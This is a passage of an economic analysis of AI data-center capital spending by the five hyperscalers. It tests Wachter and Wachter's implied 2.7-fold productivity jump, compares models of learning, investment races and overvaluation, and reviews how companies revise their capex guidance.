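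GATE's planner, by contrast, invests with certainty of a return that Potlogea and Ho equate with what the world's workers are paid in a year. Wachter and Wachter's model can be compared with GATE through their discussion of a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". They interpret the forecast as 300 million additional workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total, which is similar to the return GATE's planner expects. The AI sector would need about three further jumps to produce that much, one more than in the singularity scenario. The hyperscalers' spending requires only the first jump.

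Actual spending therefore lies between the amounts implied by Acemoglu's estimate and by GATE, and is much closer to Acemoglu's. The $2.45 trillion for 2024–2027 is a little over twice what his estimate would justify. GATE's planner would spend ten times that total worldwide in 2025 alone.

### Testing the 2.7

Wachter and Wachter published a spreadsheet, *AI transition calculator*, for trying other inputs, but the main formula is simple enough to test by hand. The largest and least certain input is the estimated $1,090 billion for 2027. Without it, the formula gives (1,362/620 + 0.75)/1.5, or about 2.0, for three years of spending.

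Continuing to remove years reveals a problem with the method.

| Last year included | Spending since the start of 2024, $ billion | Implied productivity jump |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 226 | 1.1 |
| 2025 | 607 | 1.4 |
| 2026 | 1,362 | 2.0 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 2,452 | 2.7 |

The number rises each year, and another year at $1.1 trillion would bring it to 3.2. If one jump had occurred before 2024 and companies had responded at once, the number would be the same in every row. Either the companies are still catching up with the jump, or they have kept revising their expectations upward, and we can't tell which from the formula.

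One remedy is to ignore the model's timing and extend the earlier running estimate of the companies' capital, which stood at $900 billion at the start of 2026. The estimate reaches about $1,430 billion at the end of 2026 and $2,160 billion at the end of 2027, 3.5 times the 2022 stock. If the companies want exactly that much capital, the implied jump is 3.5, and the capital has to bring in about $865 billion a year instead of $670 billion. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter report a range of 3.4 to 5.0 when they place the catch-up late in the period. The top of that range is about the multiple of the 2022 stock that the companies would own if nothing they bought had worn out.

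The other tests change one assumption at a time in the original four-year formula.

| Change | Implied productivity jump |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 |
| 2025 capex of about $450 billion (calendar years, with Microsoft's leases) | 2.75 |
| xAI, CoreWeave and other smaller builders included | 2.9 |
| Depreciation of 15% a year | 2.2 |
| Depreciation of 33% a year | 3.0 |
| $100 billion of each year's capex unrelated to AI | 5.8 |
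| Capital already growing by 10% a year in 2022, then no further growth without AI | 3.6 |
| The same, but the 10% growth would have continued without AI | 2.6 |
| Companies always saw a 50% chance of an equal jump the next year | 1.9 |

Accounting differences have little effect on the result. The 2.75 result overstates their effect because its calculation raises only the 2025 figure. Measuring 2022 the same way would probably raise the starting capital and bring the result back down.

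Depreciation matters more. The 15% rate comes from splitting a data center into a long-lived building and equipment that lasts about five years. At that rate, Wachter and Wachter calculate a jump of 2.2, but they prefer to keep 2.7 because they see the jump as a real change in productivity that shouldn't depend on depreciation conventions. That reason is weak because the 2.7 also depends on a depreciation rate. A better reason is that AI chips under heavy use may wear out or become obsolete in two to three years, which would raise the estimate.

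The assumption of a steady state in 2022 has two weaknesses. First, some of that year's capex probably paid for expansion, so the companies owned less than $620 billion of capital. If their capital had been growing by 10% a year, they owned about $443 billion, and the implied jump rises to 3.6. Second, they might have kept expanding without an AI boom, and allowing for this brings the jump back to 2.6. Flat spending in 2023 suggests that the old growth had stopped, but one year is little evidence, especially since Amazon was cutting back then.

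The second weakness, which is harder to fix, is that much of the 2022 capital consisted of warehouses, office buildings and ordinary servers. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that removing such assets would raise the implied jump. If $100 billion of capex each year had nothing to do with AI, the AI sector started with only $220 billion of capital and needed a 5.8-fold jump. The $100 billion is only an illustration, but the 2.7-fold figure covers a mix of businesses and probably understates what managers expect from AI itself.

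Finally, the calculation assumes that until 2028 nobody foresaw another jump. Wachter and Wachter call this unrealistic and expect that dropping the assumption would make the jump "somewhat" smaller. The reduction could be substantial, because a company that sees a 50% chance of higher productivity next year has to build some of the capacity in advance. If the hyperscalers had seen such a chance throughout, the same spending would fit a jump of 1.9 that has already happened and a 50% chance of another jump of 1.9.

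Companies seem to look that far ahead. Amazon told investors in October 2026 that AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, according to Fitzgerald. Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the time, more than three times its estimated capex for 2027. The 2.7 figure therefore probably reflects both what managers think AI can already do and what they hope it will do next.

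### Bubbles, rivals and caution

If AI turns out to be much less useful than managers think, Wachter and Wachter expect that customers won't pay for more of it and the investments will lose money. Share prices would fall, and some companies might miss interest payments or go bankrupt. Lower investment would then reduce the GDP gains. In their slides, 2.7 is the least that managers must believe, because the calculation allows them no profit beyond the required return. If managers are too optimistic, it is also the most that AI's true productivity could have risen.

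In The Capitol Forum's transcript, Jessica Wachter warns against learning too much from the fiber-optic boom of the 1990s, since the cables eventually proved useful. The paper makes a similar point about American railroads, which abandoned about 63% of their track, but only long after the construction boom. These examples offer limited comfort to investors in AI, because chips become obsolete much sooner than fiber-optic cables. Wachter allows that the productivity gain might arrive in 2034 instead of 2030, but at a depreciation rate of 25% a year, equipment bought in 2027 would have lost 87% of its value by 2034.

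Rivalry could also inflate the estimate, since companies that each expect to win the same customers together build too much. Wachter and Wachter respond with the firm-by-firm table, arguing that even if each company expects to be the sole survivor, its own spending still implies a large productivity jump. But the same formula produces all five values, so their average, weighted by each company's starting capital, is always exactly 2.69. Splitting up the total therefore can't show that rivalry had little effect. A company that merely expected to take customers from its competitors would also appear to expect a large productivity jump, which may partly explain Oracle's 6.1.

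Other errors would make the estimate too low. Managers may dislike risk, stick to familiar budgets or prefer a quiet life, so they invest less than their expectations justify. Companies with market power may hold back capacity to keep prices high, although Jessica Wachter sees them as "viciously competing". Windfall Trust adds that the estimate is more likely to be a lower bound if companies can't get all the computing power they want. Wachter and Wachter discuss these possibilities but don't estimate their size, so it is unclear whether the errors roughly cancel out.

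### A company without beliefs also gets a number

The method can't show that companies are forward-looking, because it assumes that they are. If the five companies had raised their budgets by 50% every year from $155 billion in 2023, without making any forecast, they would have spent $1,889 billion over 2024–2027. Applying the formula to that spending would still give an expected 2.2-fold rise in productivity.

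Jessica Wachter accepts this limit. When a listener suggested that she was assuming rational investment from the start, she replied that this was "absolutely true". She added that companies investing without thinking about the future "would be a problem for our story". She argues that large American companies have mostly allocated capital well over the past 20 years, and that companies that allocate it badly eventually shrink or fail. Her interviewer, Teddy Downey, disagreed. He argued that these companies grew largely by buying competitors and that Meta's own large projects had mostly failed.

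Higher earnings by 2030 would show that the spending had paid off, but they wouldn't settle the question either, because companies following a rule can also be lucky.

### What spending in 2028 and 2029 could show

The model's forecasts offer a better test, because they tie spending to news about AI.

In the model, companies set their 2028 budgets before they know whether a second jump will arrive in 2029. The 50% chance of that jump alone raises the best capital stock from $1,669 billion to $2,966 billion. Since three-quarters of the old stock is still usable, companies spend $1,715 billion in 2028. If they start from the $2,160 billion they would actually own by then, they need to spend only about $1.3 trillion. Slow construction could reduce that further, so 2028 is a weak test.

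The scenarios separate in 2029.

| Outcome | Spending in 2029 | Later spending per year |
|---|---|---|
| No further jump | $0.74 trillion | $0.44 trillion |
| One jump, in 2030 | $0.74 trillion | $1.19 trillion |
| One jump, in 2029 | $2.4 trillion to $5.8 trillion | $1.19 trillion |
| Jumps in both years | $2.4 trillion to $5.8 trillion | $3.19 trillion |

Companies would spend the $5.8 trillion if they could build everything they want within a year. If they close only a third of the gap, which Wachter and Wachter consider a more realistic pace, they would spend about $2.4 trillion. If there is no jump in 2029, they would only replace old equipment, and spending would fall to about a third below the estimate for 2027. That drop would fit the moderate scenario, but it would also fit a second jump that arrives a year late.

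The moderate scenario is much harsher than it sounds for the companies that build data centers. Their yearly capex would eventually settle at a little over half of what they plan to spend in 2026. Jessica Wachter expects "a massive slowdown in investment" in this case.

In the slides' gentler version, spending stays at $1.1 trillion in both 2028 and 2029. Two such years might reflect slow adjustment, but a permanent plateau would contradict the moderate scenario. The plateau would maintain a capital stock of $4.4 trillion, about seven times that of 2022, which makes sense only if productivity has jumped twice. In the slides' transformative scenario, spending rises to $1.6 trillion in 2028 and $2.5 trillion in 2029, close to the gradual path in the table.

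Spending of $1.2 trillion to $2 trillion in 2029 would fit none of the paper's scenarios well, because it is too much for replacement alone and too little for a second 2.7-fold jump. Spending would reach that range if budgets grew at a fixed rate between 5% and 35% a year after 2027, or if forward-looking companies had received more modest good news.

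## Models in which forward-looking firms accelerate or overinvest

The five hyperscalers raised their combined capex by about $75 billion in 2024 and $155 billion in 2025. In 2026 they plan to raise it by another $350 billion to $415 billion, depending on how one counts Microsoft's leases. With the standard form of adjustment costs, a company that received a single piece of good news would instead spend less each year after the news. The company in the earlier example spent 58 in the year of the news, then 56, then 54.

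The company's spending falls because each additional machine is worth less as the capital stock grows. Steeper costs slow this decline but can't reverse it. Li (2007), in *Learning By Investing*, simulated a permanent improvement in technology in a standard growth model and found that investment then fell by less than 4% over twenty years.

Construction delays could explain part of the rise. If companies had made all their investment decisions in early 2023 and a data center takes one to two years to build, spending would have climbed until about 2025 and then leveled off. The largest increase came in 2026, so something probably kept raising the value companies put on another data center. A run of good news would do that, but unless there is a reason for the news to keep arriving, the same explanation could fit almost any path of spending.

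### Learning how big a technology is

Geng Li, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, models an economy in which everyone knows that a major technology has arrived, but companies can find out how large it is only by investing in it (*Do Major Technology Advancements Lead to Overinvestment?*, 2026). He built the model to explain the information-technology boom of the 1990s and applied it to AI in July 2026.

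Productivity rises as companies install new capital, and the new capital also makes the old capital more productive. Li's example is Wal-Mart, which kept its trucks and added better systems for inventory and logistics. Output Y then depends on capital K as follows:

Y = K₀^(α−1) × K, while K is below K*

Y = A × K^α, once K reaches K*

The capital needed to use the technology fully is K* = K₀ × A^(1/(1−α)), where K₀ is the capital stock before the technology arrived, A is the factor by which the technology can eventually raise productivity, and α is capital's exponent in the production function. K* is also the best capital stock in the long run. Output rises in proportion to capital up to K*, and with diminishing returns beyond it.

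Companies know K but not A. After each round of investment, they compare their output with the first equation. If it matches, K* lies further ahead, and A must be greater than Z = (K/K₀)^(1−α). They discard all smaller values and scale up the probabilities of the rest. If φ(A) is the probability density they started with and Φ(A) is the probability that the technology's size is at most A, the new density above Z is:

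φ(A) / (1 − Φ(Z))

If output falls short, they have built past K*, and they can calculate A exactly as Y/K^α.

Suppose α is one-third, capital and output both start at 100, and the probability that the technology's size exceeds any given A is 1/A³. The expected size is then always 1.5 times the smallest size still possible. Suppose also that companies build, at each stage, the capital that would be right for the size they expect. Li shows that they would build more, because new capital also brings information and helps them adopt the technology. The true size is 2.5, so the right capital stock is 395.

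| Stage | Capital | Investment | Output | What companies learn about A | Expected A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | – | 100 | Above 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 184 | 84 | 184 | Above 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 338 | 154 | 338 | Above 2.25 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 620 | 282 | 459 | Exactly 2.5 | 2.5 |

Investment grows by 84% at each stage, even though only one technology arrives. Investment then stops because companies own 57% more capital than they need. The last unit of capital earns about a quarter less than investors require.

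### When investment accelerates

Whether spending speeds up depends on what companies believe about the sizes they have not yet ruled out. Li states the condition with the hazard rate, H(A) = φ(A)/(1 − Φ(A)). This measures how likely the technology is to reach its limit just beyond A, given that it has got as far as A. Investment accelerates if:

H(γA) / H(A) < 1/γ, for every A and every γ above 1

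With γ = 2, for example, the hazard has to fall by more than half whenever the confirmed size doubles. Each success then increases the estimated distance to the end, even as a proportion of the distance already covered.

The distribution in the example is a borderline case. Its hazard is 3/A, which halves when A doubles, so each stage is a scaled-up copy of the last and investment grows at a constant percentage rate. A hazard of 2/A + 1/A² falls slightly faster and meets the condition. Li's own example, a truncated Cauchy distribution, meets it only from about A = 2.5. Its hazard is about 0.64 at both A = 1 and A = 2.

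The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a constant hazard also produced a long boom in Li's 2007 simulations of an economy with adjustment costs and cautious consumers. Companies at first expected the technology to raise productivity by 4%, but the true gain was 20%. Investment grew by 3% a year for nine years and then fell by 22%. Just before the fall, companies expected a gain of 24%. With a falling hazard, investment grew by 5.5% a year for eight years before the boom ended, and the expected gain reached nearly 40%.

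Li also tried a uniform distribution, which has a known maximum. Investment then started high and declined, because companies grew more cautious as they approached the maximum. This means learning can explain the acceleration in AI investment only if managers see no clear ceiling on what the technology will be worth.

### Why rational companies can build too much

In the example, the chance of getting through any one stage without overshooting is 30%, so most technologies of this kind would disappoint after the first round of investment and never cause a boom. A boom occurs when a technology beats expectations several times in a row, and each success makes the next round of investment larger. A longer boom therefore tends to end with a larger surplus.

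Firms in Li's 2007 model foresee the risk of overinvesting and accept it, because stopping early would mean giving up the gains if the technology turned out to be larger. A social planner with the same information would invest the same amount. The overinvestment is therefore visible only in hindsight, and Li's answer to whether governments should curb such a boom in advance is "not necessarily".

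Long construction times make the surplus worse. If capital takes several years to build, companies' existing orders keep arriving after they discover that they have enough. If demand fell short in 2028, Anthropic and its suppliers would still be committed to capacity starting as late as 2031.

The model's growth rates of 3% to 5.5% are far below those of hyperscaler capex, but Li was simulating investment in the whole economy. The boom looks more like his model when measured across the whole US economy. Investment in equipment and intellectual property, as a share of GDP, was about 0.8 percentage points higher in early 2026 than in 2024, which put it just below its 2000 peak of 11.5%.

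A harder problem is that the companies in Li's model learn only from their own investment. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet sell similar cloud services and publish results every quarter, so each could delay investing and learn about demand from the others' results. When Li allowed companies to learn from one another, some chose to wait. None of the five hyperscalers seems to be waiting, perhaps because a company that waits could lose customers to those that build.

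### A race for a few dominant positions

Li mentions that winner-takes-all competition could draw every company into the boom. *The AI investment race*, by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, models this kind of competition. It assumes that companies compete for a few dominant positions and that the winners take most of the revenue. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, published the paper in July 2026.

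The textbook version of a contest shows why companies spend too much in a race. Suppose n companies compete for a prize worth V, and each company's chance of winning is its share of their total spending. Each then spends:

V × (n − 1) / n²

If five companies compete for a prize of 100, each spends 16 and together they spend 80. If all five halved their spending, each would still have a one-in-five chance of winning, and the group would save 40. No company does this alone, because its chance would fall to one in nine. With only two companies, each would spend 25, or 50 in total.

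Rungcharoenkitkul models a dynamic race in which investment has social returns, unlike a contest where spending decides who wins but produces nothing. He calibrated the model with company accounts and disclosed deals, and found that companies invest about 1.5 times the socially efficient amount in a conservative baseline. They invest about three times the efficient amount where demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy little more when prices fall. Extra capacity then benefits customers less, but a company can still use it to take business from its rivals.

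If these ratios applied directly to the $795 billion that the five hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026, the efficient amount would be $530 billion in the baseline and $265 billion with less elastic demand. The second figure is less than the companies spent in 2025.

Debt makes the investment race more dangerous. Companies that borrow to invest early are less able to wait if revenue disappoints. When several of them must sell specialized equipment at once, its price collapses because few outsiders can use it, and the losses grow with the amount of debt. The companies also own stakes in one another, so one failure can spread. According to Fortune (2026), the BIS's annual report uses a similar contest model, in which stronger competition reduces the sector's total payoff after investment costs and can make it negative in adverse scenarios.

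After the telecommunications bust of 2001, new companies benefited from buying long-lived surplus equipment cheaply. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, argue that this won't happen with AI chips because their useful lives are too short.

A race between companies explains high spending more easily than accelerating spending. Companies that want a head start should commit early, so spending should be concentrated near the beginning of the boom. In the textbook contest model, total spending rises only if the prize grows or more companies enter. The five hyperscalers were all in the market by 2023, so a race probably can't explain why the largest increase came in 2026 unless the expected prize also grew.

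### Overvaluation that leaves lasting capital

Investors may also have valued AI companies too highly. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) describes how such overvaluation could permanently enlarge the economy even if share prices later fell.

In his model, AI capital does work that people used to do, so more of the economy's income goes to the owners of capital. As owners get richer, they save a larger share of their income and become content with a lower return. In the long run, the interest rate R depends on their wealth W:

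R = ρ / (1 + θW)

Here ρ measures how impatient owners are, and θ measures how strongly they want to hold wealth for its own sake. A lower interest rate makes more capital worth maintaining, which makes the owners richer still.

This feedback depends on AI temporarily preventing the usual decline in returns to extra capital. As companies add AI capital and ordinary capital together, each unit of capital keeps earning the same amount. Eventually, limits on data, power or companies' ability to use AI bring diminishing returns back.

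The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of capital, with a threshold between them. In Caballero's numerical example, which he doesn't calibrate to real data, the high level is 33% above the low one, and the threshold is 11% above it. The formula gives an interest rate of about 3.0% at the low level and 2.6% at the high level. Wages are higher at the high level, but workers receive a smaller share of income.

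If shares were always priced correctly, the economy would never move from the low level to the high one. All the new capital would be justified only at a low interest rate, which depends on wealth that doesn't exist yet and that no investor can create alone. But if investors temporarily overestimate the return on capital, share prices rise and companies invest more. Interest rates rise during this phase because companies need more funds before the extra saving arrives.

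Investors then learn that the extra return doesn't exist. If capital has already passed the threshold, share prices fall but the economy still reaches the high level. If not, investment drops and the economy drifts back. In the example, investors initially expect five percentage points of extra return. The boom succeeds if they learn slowly and still expect 3.3 points after ten years, but fails if their estimate falls to 2.5 points after one year.

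The investors in Caballero's model are forward-looking but not fully rational. They price shares as if their current estimate were permanent, although they revise it as evidence comes in. A June 2026 version of the paper called these beliefs extrapolative, while the July version describes them as Bayesian learning from an optimistic starting point.

There are two reasons to doubt that hyperscaler capex could have this effect soon. First, by the earlier running estimate, the five companies will own about $1.4 trillion of AI capital at the end of 2026. That is 0.3% of Epoch AI's $450 trillion figure for the world's capital stock, far less than an 11% rise. Second, AI capital loses value quickly. Capital in Caballero's example depreciates by 5% a year and takes more than 13 years to lose half its value. At the 25% rate that Wachter and Wachter assume for AI, that takes about two and a half years,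 so a boom has to last longer to leave much capital behind.

In one scenario in the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*, the shift in income from workers to owners instead leads companies to stop automating, because displaced workers buy less and companies foresee a shrinking market. Growth rises at first but later falls below its old trend of 2% a year. This doesn't happen in Caballero's model because owners' extra saving always finances more investment. Whether it would do so in practice depends on whether there are enough buyers for what the new capital produces.

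Caballero's model has the same weakness as the race in explaining the path of spending. In it, investors are most optimistic at the beginning, so investment should be highest relative to the capital stock early on. Spending would keep accelerating only if optimism grew over time.

### Too much by one measure and too little by another

Rungcharoenkitkul finds that companies in a race invest 1.5 to three times the efficient amount. GATE's planner would have spent $25 trillion in 2025, about 42 times the broader $600 billion estimate of actual spending. These ratios aren't directly comparable. Rungcharoenkitkul's compares two outcomes in the same model, with the same technology. GATE's compares a planner in a model with real companies, so it also reflects any differences between the model's technology and real technology.

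A small example shows how much depends on whose gains are counted. Suppose five equal companies sell computing capacity that costs them $1 per unit to provide. If they offer Q units in total, customers pay 10/√Q dollars per unit.

| Who chooses the capacity | Capacity | Price | Companies' profit | Customers' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner of all five companies | 25 | $2.00 | $25 | $50 | $75 |
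| Five competing companies | 81 | $1.11 | $9 | $90 | $99 |
| A planner who counts everyone | 100 | $1.00 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

The competing companies build more than three times what would be best for their shareholders, which would look like enormous overinvestment to someone who considered only the sector's profits. They still build 19% less than would be best for society.

Rungcharoenkitkul compares investment with the socially optimal level, so this kind of competition alone is not enough to produce his result. At 150 units, the companies in the example would pay $150 and take in about $122. They would accept that loss only if they overestimated demand or expected a dominant position to repay them later. He assumes that a few winners take most of the market, which gives companies the second reason.

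The assumed value of AI matters even more. If customers were willing to pay twice as much for the same capacity, the planner would build 400 units instead of 100, and companies that had built 150 in a race for the smaller market would have built far too few. GATE assumes that AI will certainly do all human work. Rungcharoenkitkul based his calibration on companies' accounts and deals, which reflect a much smaller business. According to the BIS's annual report, most estimates of AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth over a long horizon are below 1%. The 2.7-fold productivity jump that Wachter and Wachter infer from the spending lies between these views.

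| Model | Benchmark for spending | Assumed value of AI | Whose returns count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE | A planner with perfect foresight | All human work, with certainty | One household that receives everything |
| BIS race | The socially efficient amount, without the race | Calibrated to accounts and deals | Society, compared with what rivals seek for themselves |
| Li | What companies would have built had they known A | Unknown until companies overshoot | One household, which owns the companies |
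| Caballero | Investment at correct share prices | Enough to sustain a high-capital economy | Owners who finance the boom, and workers through wages |

The BIS and GATE results can both hold. If a race inflated actual spending by a factor of 1.5, companies without rivals would have spent only about $400 billion. GATE's planner would have spent 63 times that amount, compared with 42 times actual spending. The race would then have moved spending toward the planner's level but left it far too low. If AI's value is closer to what company accounts support, the planner's level is based on too high a value, and the excess that the BIS finds is the more relevant result.

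Companies can also overinvest in one area while underinvesting in another, which total capex can't show. For example, they may build competing data centers for the same customers while neglecting research that would mostly benefit others.

### How to tell learning, racing and overvaluation apart

The return on the newest equipment is the most direct evidence for distinguishing these explanations. In Li's model, each added unit of capital earns as much as the one before it until companies overshoot, and then the return drops suddenly. In the worked example, the first 238 units of new capital add 238 to output, and the next 282 add only 121. If companies are racing one another, the sector's return should fall more gradually as they build, and their market shares should change little. If investors are too optimistic, returns should fall short of their expectations from the start.

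This is hard to measure from companies' accounts because much of the equipment they pay for is not yet in use. A useful measure would be the ratio of revenue to capacity already in use. If that ratio held steady and then fell suddenly at several companies, it would be evidence of learning, although a recession could produce the same pattern.

A large competitor's withdrawal would also help distinguish between the explanations. In the textbook contest, when one of five companies leaves, each of the other four raises its spending from 16 to about 19, and the total falls from 80 to 75. Companies that learn only from their own results would not react. If the others cut their budgets, they probably took the withdrawal as bad news about AI itself.

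Share prices and interest rates give weaker evidence. In Li's model, companies' market value falls when the technology arrives and stays low until they overshoot, because high interest rates reduce the value of future profits. Li admits that the 1990s looked different and suggests that money from abroad kept interest rates down. In Caballero's model, share prices and interest rates are high during the boom, and returns are disappointing.

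High share prices alone don't show that investors are wrong. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* explains that any test of whether a price is too high also tests the analyst's estimate of what the asset is worth. *Financing the AI boom*, a January 2026 BIS bulletin, points out that equity prices have run far ahead of prices in debt markets. Shareholders may be too optimistic, but the gap could also exist if they and lenders share the same forecast, because shareholders' gains have no upper limit if AI succeeds, while lenders only get their money back with interest.

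Interest rates are just as hard to interpret. Caballero cites Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi's finding that long-term US government bond yields fall around major AI model releases. He takes this as a sign that investors expect an economy with abundant capital and low interest rates. In the BIS's simulations, by contrast, AI that transforms growth raises the natural rate of interest, the rate consistent with stable prices and full employment. Falling yields could therefore also mean that investors expect less growth from AI than its builders do.

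How companies pay for their investment may be more revealing. According to the BIS bulletin, they had been relying on cash from their operations and will increasingly have to borrow. Overvalued shares can't easily explain the start of a boom that companies financed with their own cash, though high share prices may still have encouraged managers to invest. As borrowing grows, the moods of lenders and shareholders should matter more. If share prices fell sharply while demand for computing stayed strong, companies driven by overvaluation would cut their budgets, while those still learning from strong sales would have little reason to unless credit also became scarce.

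## How companies set and revise their budgets

None of the five hyperscalers has kept its capex at a fixed share of revenue since 2022. The table shows each company's capital intensity. Figures up to 2025 are capex from Wachter and Wachter divided by revenue from the companies' annual reports. The company figures for 2026 are Chalfin and Pugh's February estimates, and the group figure is Wachter and Wachter's June forecasts divided by the revenue those estimates imply.

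| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12% | 9% | 13% | 18% | 25% |
| Alphabet | 11% | 10% | 15% | 23% | 46% |
| Microsoft | 12% | 13% | 18% | 23% | 47% |
| Meta | 27% | 21% | 24% | 36% | 54% |
| Oracle | 11% | 17% | 13% | 37% | 86% |
| All five | 13% | 12% | 16% | 23% | 40% |

Two of the increases in 2026 look larger than they are. Alphabet's 46% implies sales of about $390 billion, which is less than its revenue in 2025, so CreditSights probably subtracts what Google pays its partners for traffic. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates a ratio of 40.3% for the third quarter of 2026, up from 23.4% a year earlier. Microsoft's figures include finance leases only in 2026, and with those leases its ratio was already about 39% in calendar 2025.

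If the five companies had kept investing 13% of revenue, they would spend about $250 billion in 2026 instead of $795 billion. Their revenue has grown by roughly two-thirds since 2022, and the share they invest has tripled.

A budget rule based on cloud revenue, which is what most of the companies' equipment earns, doesn't fit Amazon's accounts either. AWS spent $51.1 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald, or 111% of its sales. A year earlier, the ratio was about 77%.

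Over the past year, Microsoft has come closest to spending a steady share of its revenue on capex. That share rose from about 45% in the third quarter of 2025 to 49% a year later, when revenue was $92.3 billion according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*. But the new treatment of leases lowers the 49% figure, and over four years Microsoft's share has changed as much as Alphabet's.

### Spending more than the business brings in

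A company might also limit its capex to the cash it generates from operations. Free cash flow, which is that cash minus capex, is how much more the company could spend under such a limit. Over the twelve months to September 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had combined free cash flow of $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

Amazon has passed the limit. It reports that its operations brought in $168.3 billion in cash over those twelve months, but its free cash flow was negative $42.4 billion. It therefore spent 125% of its operating cash flow on property and equipment, up from 89% a year earlier.

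Alphabet's capex equaled 121% of its operating cash flow in the third quarter, partly because it paid a $5.2 billion European fine and put $3.2 billion into inventory, most likely its own chips for sale. Without these unusual payments, its free cash flow would have been about −$0.7 billion instead of −$9.1 billion. The ratio for the first nine months is a fairer measure. It was 104%, up from 57% in the same months of 2025.

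Alphabet also raised over four times what it needed to cover the quarter's shortfall, probably because it expects larger bills. According to Rijo, it sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares, and it bought back no stock.

The cash limit may still apply at Microsoft, which told investors in July that it expected free cash flow to stay positive through June 2027. But Microsoft can stay within such a limit and still expand quickly because it rents many of its data centers and pays for them over many years. Most new leases no longer count as capex.

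Amazon's capex fits well with a rule of adding a fixed percentage to the previous year's budget. It rose by 57% in 2024 and 59% in 2025, and the company's guidance for 2026 implies another 67%. Alphabet's growth rates for the same years are about 66%, 72% and 120%, and Meta's are 39%, 85% and 94%. If Alphabet and Meta also used this kind of rule, they must have raised the percentage over the period.

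### Why guidance for 2026 rose

Companies also revise their budgets during the year, and these revisions are more informative than the annual totals. The table gives guidance for 2026 in billions of dollars, from Fitzgerald. It adds back the $15 billion of leases that Microsoft reclassified in July so that the figures are comparable.

| Company | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
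| Amazon | 200 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (estimate) | 190 | 190 | 185 |
| Total | 640+ | 695–725 | 735–760 | 735–755 |

Fitzgerald's July total was $735 billion to $750 billion, although his figures for individual companies add up to as much as $760 billion. Under Microsoft's new lease accounting, the October total is $720 billion to $740 billion.

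Most of the increase between January and April comes from Microsoft, but its January figure was Fitzgerald's estimate, not guidance. The other three companies' combined guidance, taken at the midpoints, rose 11% over the year, from $505 billion in January to $520 billion in April, $558 billion in July and $560 billion in October.

Amazon and Alphabet accounted for $35 billion of the $38 billion increase in July, for reasons that had little to do with new beliefs about AI. Amazon added $20 billion because memory had become more expensive. Alphabet added $15 billion and said that suppliers were delivering capacity sooner.

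When prices rose, Amazon paid more and kept its plans, presumably because it still expected the equipment to earn back its cost. A company with a fixed budget in dollars would have bought fewer chips.

The one cut in October also came from the supply side. Bishop (2026) notes in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* that Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter, after forecasting more than $50 billion. Outside suppliers had delivered capacity late. Such a delay postpones spending but doesn't show that Microsoft wants to spend less.

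Guidance was less accurate in earlier years. The next table compares the spending companies announced in January or February with what they then spent, in billions of dollars.

| Company and year | Early guidance | Capex | Difference from midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | 30–37 | 39 | 16% |
| Meta, 2025 | 60–65 | 72 | 15% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | 75 | 91 | 21% |
| Amazon, 2025 | about 100 | 132 | 32% |

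### Slow learning or repeated good news

Someone who uses all the available information should not be able to predict their own next revision. Suppose a company thinks there is an even chance that a large customer will sign a contract. It will spend $210 billion if the customer signs and $190 billion otherwise, so its best forecast is $200 billion. The forecast will soon change by $10 billion, but nobody can know in which direction. In general, if F₁ is today's forecast and F₂ is the next one:

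expected value of (F₂ − F₁), given what the forecaster knows today = 0

A run of increases therefore suggests that the forecaster updates too slowly or has received several pieces of good news. Suppose a company's best estimate jumps from $200 billion to $240 billion, but each time it publishes guidance, it closes only half of the remaining gap between its previous guidance and that estimate. It will announce $220 billion, then $230 billion, then $235 billion. A company that updates fully would announce the same figures if three pieces of good news raised its estimate by $20 billion, $10 billion and $5 billion.

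A few years of data can't distinguish slow forecasters from well-informed ones. If a well-informed forecaster has an even chance of being too low in any year, the chance of three low forecasts in a row is one in eight. If a slow forecaster is too low 80% of the time during a boom, the chance is about one in two. Three low years therefore favor slow updating by only about four to one, and six would favor it by about 17 to one. Five companies don't provide five independent tests, because they all receive much the same news.

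Companies may also publish low figures deliberately. A finance chief might include only projects the company has already approved and add others during the year. Guidance would then rise in most years even if the company's private forecast was unbiased.

Outside analysts have made larger errors than the companies. Goldman Sachs noted in December 2025 that analysts had started both 2024 and 2025 expecting hyperscaler capex to grow by about 20%, and that it grew by more than 50% in both years. Growth of 20% would have brought the five-firm total to $180 billion in 2024 and $271 billion in 2025, but the companies spent $226 billion and $381 billion.

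In November 2025, Chalfin and Pugh estimated that the five companies would spend $600 billion in 2026. They raised this to $620 billion in January and to $750 billion in February, after the companies published their guidance. Their January estimate was 22% below the October guidance, although their forecasts for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had been well above the consensus.

Analysts' forecasts for 2024 were about 20% too low, and they could have allowed for a similar error the next year, so it seems likely that they updated slowly. But analysts don't set the budgets, so the size of their errors mainly shows that the companies did not follow a simple rule that outsiders could work out from past accounts.

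### Leases and purchase contracts

Companies have also committed to large amounts of spending in future years. Microsoft discloses the value of leases it has signed that have not yet started. According to Wachter and Wachter, these leases totaled $92.7 billion in June 2025, $155.1 billion in December 2025 and $196.6 billion in March 2026. The total had reached $329.1 billion by the end of June 2026, as 钟 (2026) reports in *微软第四财季新增数据中心租约超1300亿美元，AI算力扩张加速*.

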